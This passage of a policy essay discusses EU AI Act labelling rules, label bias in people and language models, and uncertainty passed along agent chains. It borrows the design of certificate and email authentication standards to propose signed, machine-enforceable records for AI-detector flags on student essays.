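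The law exempts "standard editing" from marking. Covington, a law firm, reported that the draft guidelines exempted noise reduction and minor colour adjustments but not the removal of objects. This may leave photographers unsure whether removing a speck of dust is exempt. EuroCommerce (2026), a trade body for retailers, complained in June that "standard editing" and "substantially altered" were too unclear to apply to routine work such as improving product photos.

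Compliance is also a signal that readers can overinterpret. The guidelines point out that meeting the transparency duties doesn't mean that a system or its output is lawful. The code says the visible label is meant to tell people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. Someone who sees "AI" on a video will probably never see either statement.

### Language models as readers

Article 50 doesn't cover messages that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) send only to each other. But agents increasingly read signals on people's behalf, and even a tag irrelevant to the question can change their judgement.

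*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants picked the passage that best matched a given literary style. Some saw labels naming the author as human or AI. They chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were accurate and 61.5% of the time when the labels were false. Thirteen AI models also favoured passages labelled as human-written, even when the AI label read "written by an award-winning AI", so the bias didn't depend on unflattering wording.

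*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found much smaller effects. Models rated their agreement with short statements attributed to a person, a language model or nobody. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85% for a model from Mistral and raised it by 0.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Attributing a statement to a person also raised o3-mini's agreement, by 0.67%.

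Part of the contrast may come from the tasks. When a model has to choose between two similar passages, a slight preference can flip the answer, but on a rating scale it moves the score by a fraction of a point. These models are also old now. A developer can test a current one the same way by running each input with the true tag, a false tag and no tag. If the tag changes an answer that it shouldn't affect, the simplest remedy is to withhold the tag. For example, a program that grades an essay's structure doesn't need a detector's flag as input.

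Uncertainty is harder to handle because the next agent usually needs it. Suppose one agent looks up a medicine dose and has an 80% chance of being right. A second agent summarises the finding and a third turns the summary into advice, and each does its step correctly 95% of the time. If the later agents never fix an earlier mistake, the chance that the advice is right is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 72%. But if the third agent reports only its confidence in its own step, the patient sees 95% instead of 72%.

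Replacing a probability with a word such as "possible" would make overinterpretation worse, given how language models interpret such words. Each agent should pass on the probability with the event it refers to ("80% that this is the adult dose"), and add its own uncertainty without overwriting the previous agent's. It should also pass on the source of the finding. Otherwise, three agents that read the same faulty web page will look like three independent sources that agree.

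The Commission's guidelines cover the end of the chain, where a person is involved. Under them, an agent should tell the person instructing it that it is an AI, and should do so at key steps, including when it relies on the output of other AI systems. The patient would then know that AI was involved, but not that the real figure was 72%.

### Certificates that software must reject

Engineers dealt with a version of this problem decades ago in X.509, the certificate format behind secure websites and Content Credentials. An X.509 certificate can contain extensions, which are fields that the basic format doesn't include. The issuer marks each extension as critical or non-critical. Under the internet standard RFC 5280, software must reject a certificate if it finds a critical extension that it doesn't recognise or can't process. It may ignore a non-critical extension that it doesn't recognise.

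Suppose a company is authorized to issue certificates only for its own web addresses. An extension called "name constraints" records that limit. A program that ignored the extension would accept a certificate from this company for a bank's website. If the extension is marked critical, a program too old to process it must reject the certificate.

Certificate issuers also use the rule to make draft certificates unusable. Before issuing a certificate, they can send a draft to public logs that help people spot fraudulent ones. The draft contains a critical "poison" extension that ordinary software can't process, so nobody can use the draft to impersonate a website.

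For years, though, some widely used software couldn't process name constraints, and marking them critical would have cut its users off from legitimate sites. The industry's rules therefore let issuers mark the constraints non-critical for the time being, contrary to RFC 5280. Older software could then ignore them, which the critical marking was supposed to prevent. A designer who marks every field critical can expect the same pressure for exceptions, so it is better to reserve the marking for the few limits that would be dangerous to lose.

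### Email results that name the check

When an email arrives, the receiving server can run several checks and record the results in a header, following another standard, RFC 8601. For example, the result "dkim=pass header.d=shop.example" means that the message carried a valid DKIM signature (a type of digital signature for email) from the domain shop.example. Other results include "none" for a message with no signature, "fail" for an invalid one and "temperror" for a temporary fault that stopped the check.

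The standard warns that a pass doesn't make a message trustworthy. A fraudster can register a domain, sign every message correctly and pass. The result is still much more useful to a program that reads the header than "email verified" would be, because it names both the check and the domain. The program can, for example, look up the reputation of shop.example.

Email has two other features worth copying. A server has to delete any incoming header falsely labeled as its own result, since otherwise a fraudster could write "pass" into the message. The second feature deals with mailing lists, which usually break a message's original signature when they add a footer. A later standard called ARC lets the list's server attach the results it recorded on arrival and sign them. The final server still has to decide whether to trust the mailing list, but the earlier result is preserved.

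### A record for a flagged essay

A record for an essay flag should name the check, as the email standard does, and attach limits that software can't skip, as the certificate standard does. The detector and newspaper in the table are invented, and nobody has tested this exact design on teachers or editors.

| Field | Flagged essay | Signed photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and subject | 4417, with a hash of the essay file | 902, with a hash of the image file |
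| Exact claim | The detector classed 30 of the 48 sentences it could score as AI-written | The file hasn't changed since Riverside News signed it on 3 November 2026 |
| What it does not establish | Who had the ideas, how the student used AI, or whether the student broke a rule | Whether the street flooded, or whether the caption is right |
| Method and version | Statistical detector, version 4.2, run on 12 November 2026; flags essays at 20% of sentences or more | C2PA signature check, validator version 2.1, including an online check for revoked certificates |
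| Error rates and population tested | Flagged 3 of 2,000 human essays by first-year students, 1,640 of 2,000 AI-written essays, and 1,100 of 2,000 human drafts that AI had edited | Not measured for staged scenes or false captions |
| Result state | AI indicated | Checked: signature valid, signer on trust list |
| Expiry | 12 May 2027, or earlier if the developer withdraws version 4.2 | After 30 days, or earlier if the issuer revokes the certificate |
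| Uses allowed | Asking the student about the essay; looking at drafts | Showing who signed the file and when |
| Uses barred | Lowering a mark or withholding results on this evidence alone | Displaying "verified" or "true" |
| How to contest it | Write to the academic integrity office within 20 working days; no penalty in the meantime | Contact the newspaper's corrections desk or the certificate issuer |

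The claim describes what the software did, in units a teacher can check. "30 of the 48 sentences" is harder to mistake for a probability than "63% AI". The next field should list the mistakes readers actually make, which a developer can find by testing how people interpret the signal. A generic notice such as "results may be inaccurate" doesn't belong there because it doesn't rule out any particular conclusion.

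Error rates need the most room. The first two figures, a false positive rate of 0.15% and a detection rate of 82%, make the detector look excellent but don't show how often it flags essays that AI only edited. Suppose a course allows students to have AI edit their drafts. Of 1,000 essays, AI wrote 50 and edited 200, and students wrote the other 750 alone. The detector flags about 41 of the AI-written essays, 110 of the AI-edited ones and one of those students wrote alone. Roughly 72% of the flags then fall on students who used AI in a way the course allows. A panel could work this out from the full record, but not from the false positive rate alone.

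"Not measured" is a valid value for this field. A hash comparison almost never gives a wrong result by accident, but nobody has measured how often validly signed photos mislead people.

The method field will matter more as text watermarks spread. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text. Under the EU code, providers may restrict checks for such marks to verified experts, including educational institutions. A university could soon have some flags from watermarks and others from statistical detectors. These are different kinds of evidence, and a shared "AI flag" column would not distinguish them.

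Software can enforce a ban on a particular use only if the record stores the ban as a code, because a program can't do much with a sentence like "please use responsibly". If the record contains an agreed code for "no penalty on this evidence alone", the marking system can keep its penalty button disabled until a teacher enters other evidence.

The issuer signs the claim and its limits together, so deleting a field invalidates the signature. A clerk can still type "flagged for AI" into another system, but that copy has no signature, and a panel can insist on seeing the original.

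### What the receiving software must do

For the essay, the issuer could mark the result state, expiry and prohibited uses as critical fields. The receiving program then follows fixed rules.

| What the program finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| A required field is missing | Hold the result back from anyone making a decision and ask the issuer for a complete record, without filling in a default |
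| It doesn't recognise a field that is critical | Refuse to use the result |
| It doesn't recognise a field that isn't critical | Ignore the field, but pass it on unchanged |
| It knows the field but not the value, such as a new result state | Apply the rule for an unrecognised field, without picking the nearest familiar value |
| The record has expired | Block new decisions based on it, keep it for appeals and run a new check if someone needs one |
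| The signature doesn't match | Treat the record as altered and show no result |

A program that rejects a result must not make it look like a clean one. A marking system that can't read a record, for example, should display "result unavailable" instead of a blank space, which a reader could mistake for a clean result.

The safe response also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. When a browser rejects a certificate, the worst outcome is usually that someone can't open a website. If a marking system rejects a flag, a cheating student may go unquestioned for a while, which is better than punishing an innocent one. But a school that silently dropped a gun alert because of an unknown field could miss a real gun. That alert should go straight to a trained reviewer, with a note that the software couldn't read all of it.

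A program that shortens a record creates a new signal and should issue it under its own name, similar to how ARC works for email. It should also include the original record's number, so that a later reader can see when two entries in a student's file come from one check. The summary can be less detailed than the original but must not claim more. For example, it can change "possibly AI-edited" to "possible AI use", but not to "AI-written".

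### Objections

Most of the ten-field record is for software, just as browsers process certificate extensions that their users never see. A teacher might see only this: "Software classed 30 of 48 sentences as AI-written. This can't show whether the student broke a rule. Talk to the student before deciding anything." The disabled penalty button does more than those sentences to prevent a hasty decision. A teacher in a hurry can still get around it by typing "see essay" into the box for other evidence, so someone would have to review a sample of those entries.

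Issuers may also understate their error rates, since a low figure helps sell the product, and a signature proves only who stated the figure. But customers can check a precise claim. If a detector's record gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, a university can run the detector on 1,000 essays written before ChatGPT and expect it to flag about one. If the stated rate were correct, five or more flags would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to challenge the vendor. The record should also name whoever did the testing, because an independent test deserves more weight than the vendor's own.

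The complaint that limits can shift blame is harder to answer. A vendor could bar disciplinary use in its records, advertise the product to disciplinary offices and then point to the barred-use field when a student sues. A limit like that protects the vendor more than the student. One way to detect this is to compare the barred uses with the product's advertising and its buttons. If the software offers a "report for misconduct" button next to a score that the record bars from misconduct cases, the vendor shares responsibility for the consequences. The record can at least make the vendor answerable for the claim and the error rates, and the university answerable for how its staff use them.

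None of this works if programs can ignore the rules without consequence. The critical marking works in certificates because a few browser makers control most of the software that reads them, and even they had to accept an exception. No one has comparable control over student databases or recruitment systems. The EU can fine companies that don't mark AI output. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) describes a Polish office, which has operated since 28 October, as the first fully established national body in the EU for enforcing the AI Act. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and fine them. But common technical standards for marking are still unfinished, and Article 50 doesn't require a university to keep an error rate beside a flag.

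For now, buyers have the most practical leverage. Before signing a contract, a university could send a supplier's system seven test records, one that is complete and one for each row of the table above. The system passes if it displays the complete record correctly and handles the other six according to the rules. The university should repeat the test after every major update, because an update may drop a column that contains the limits.
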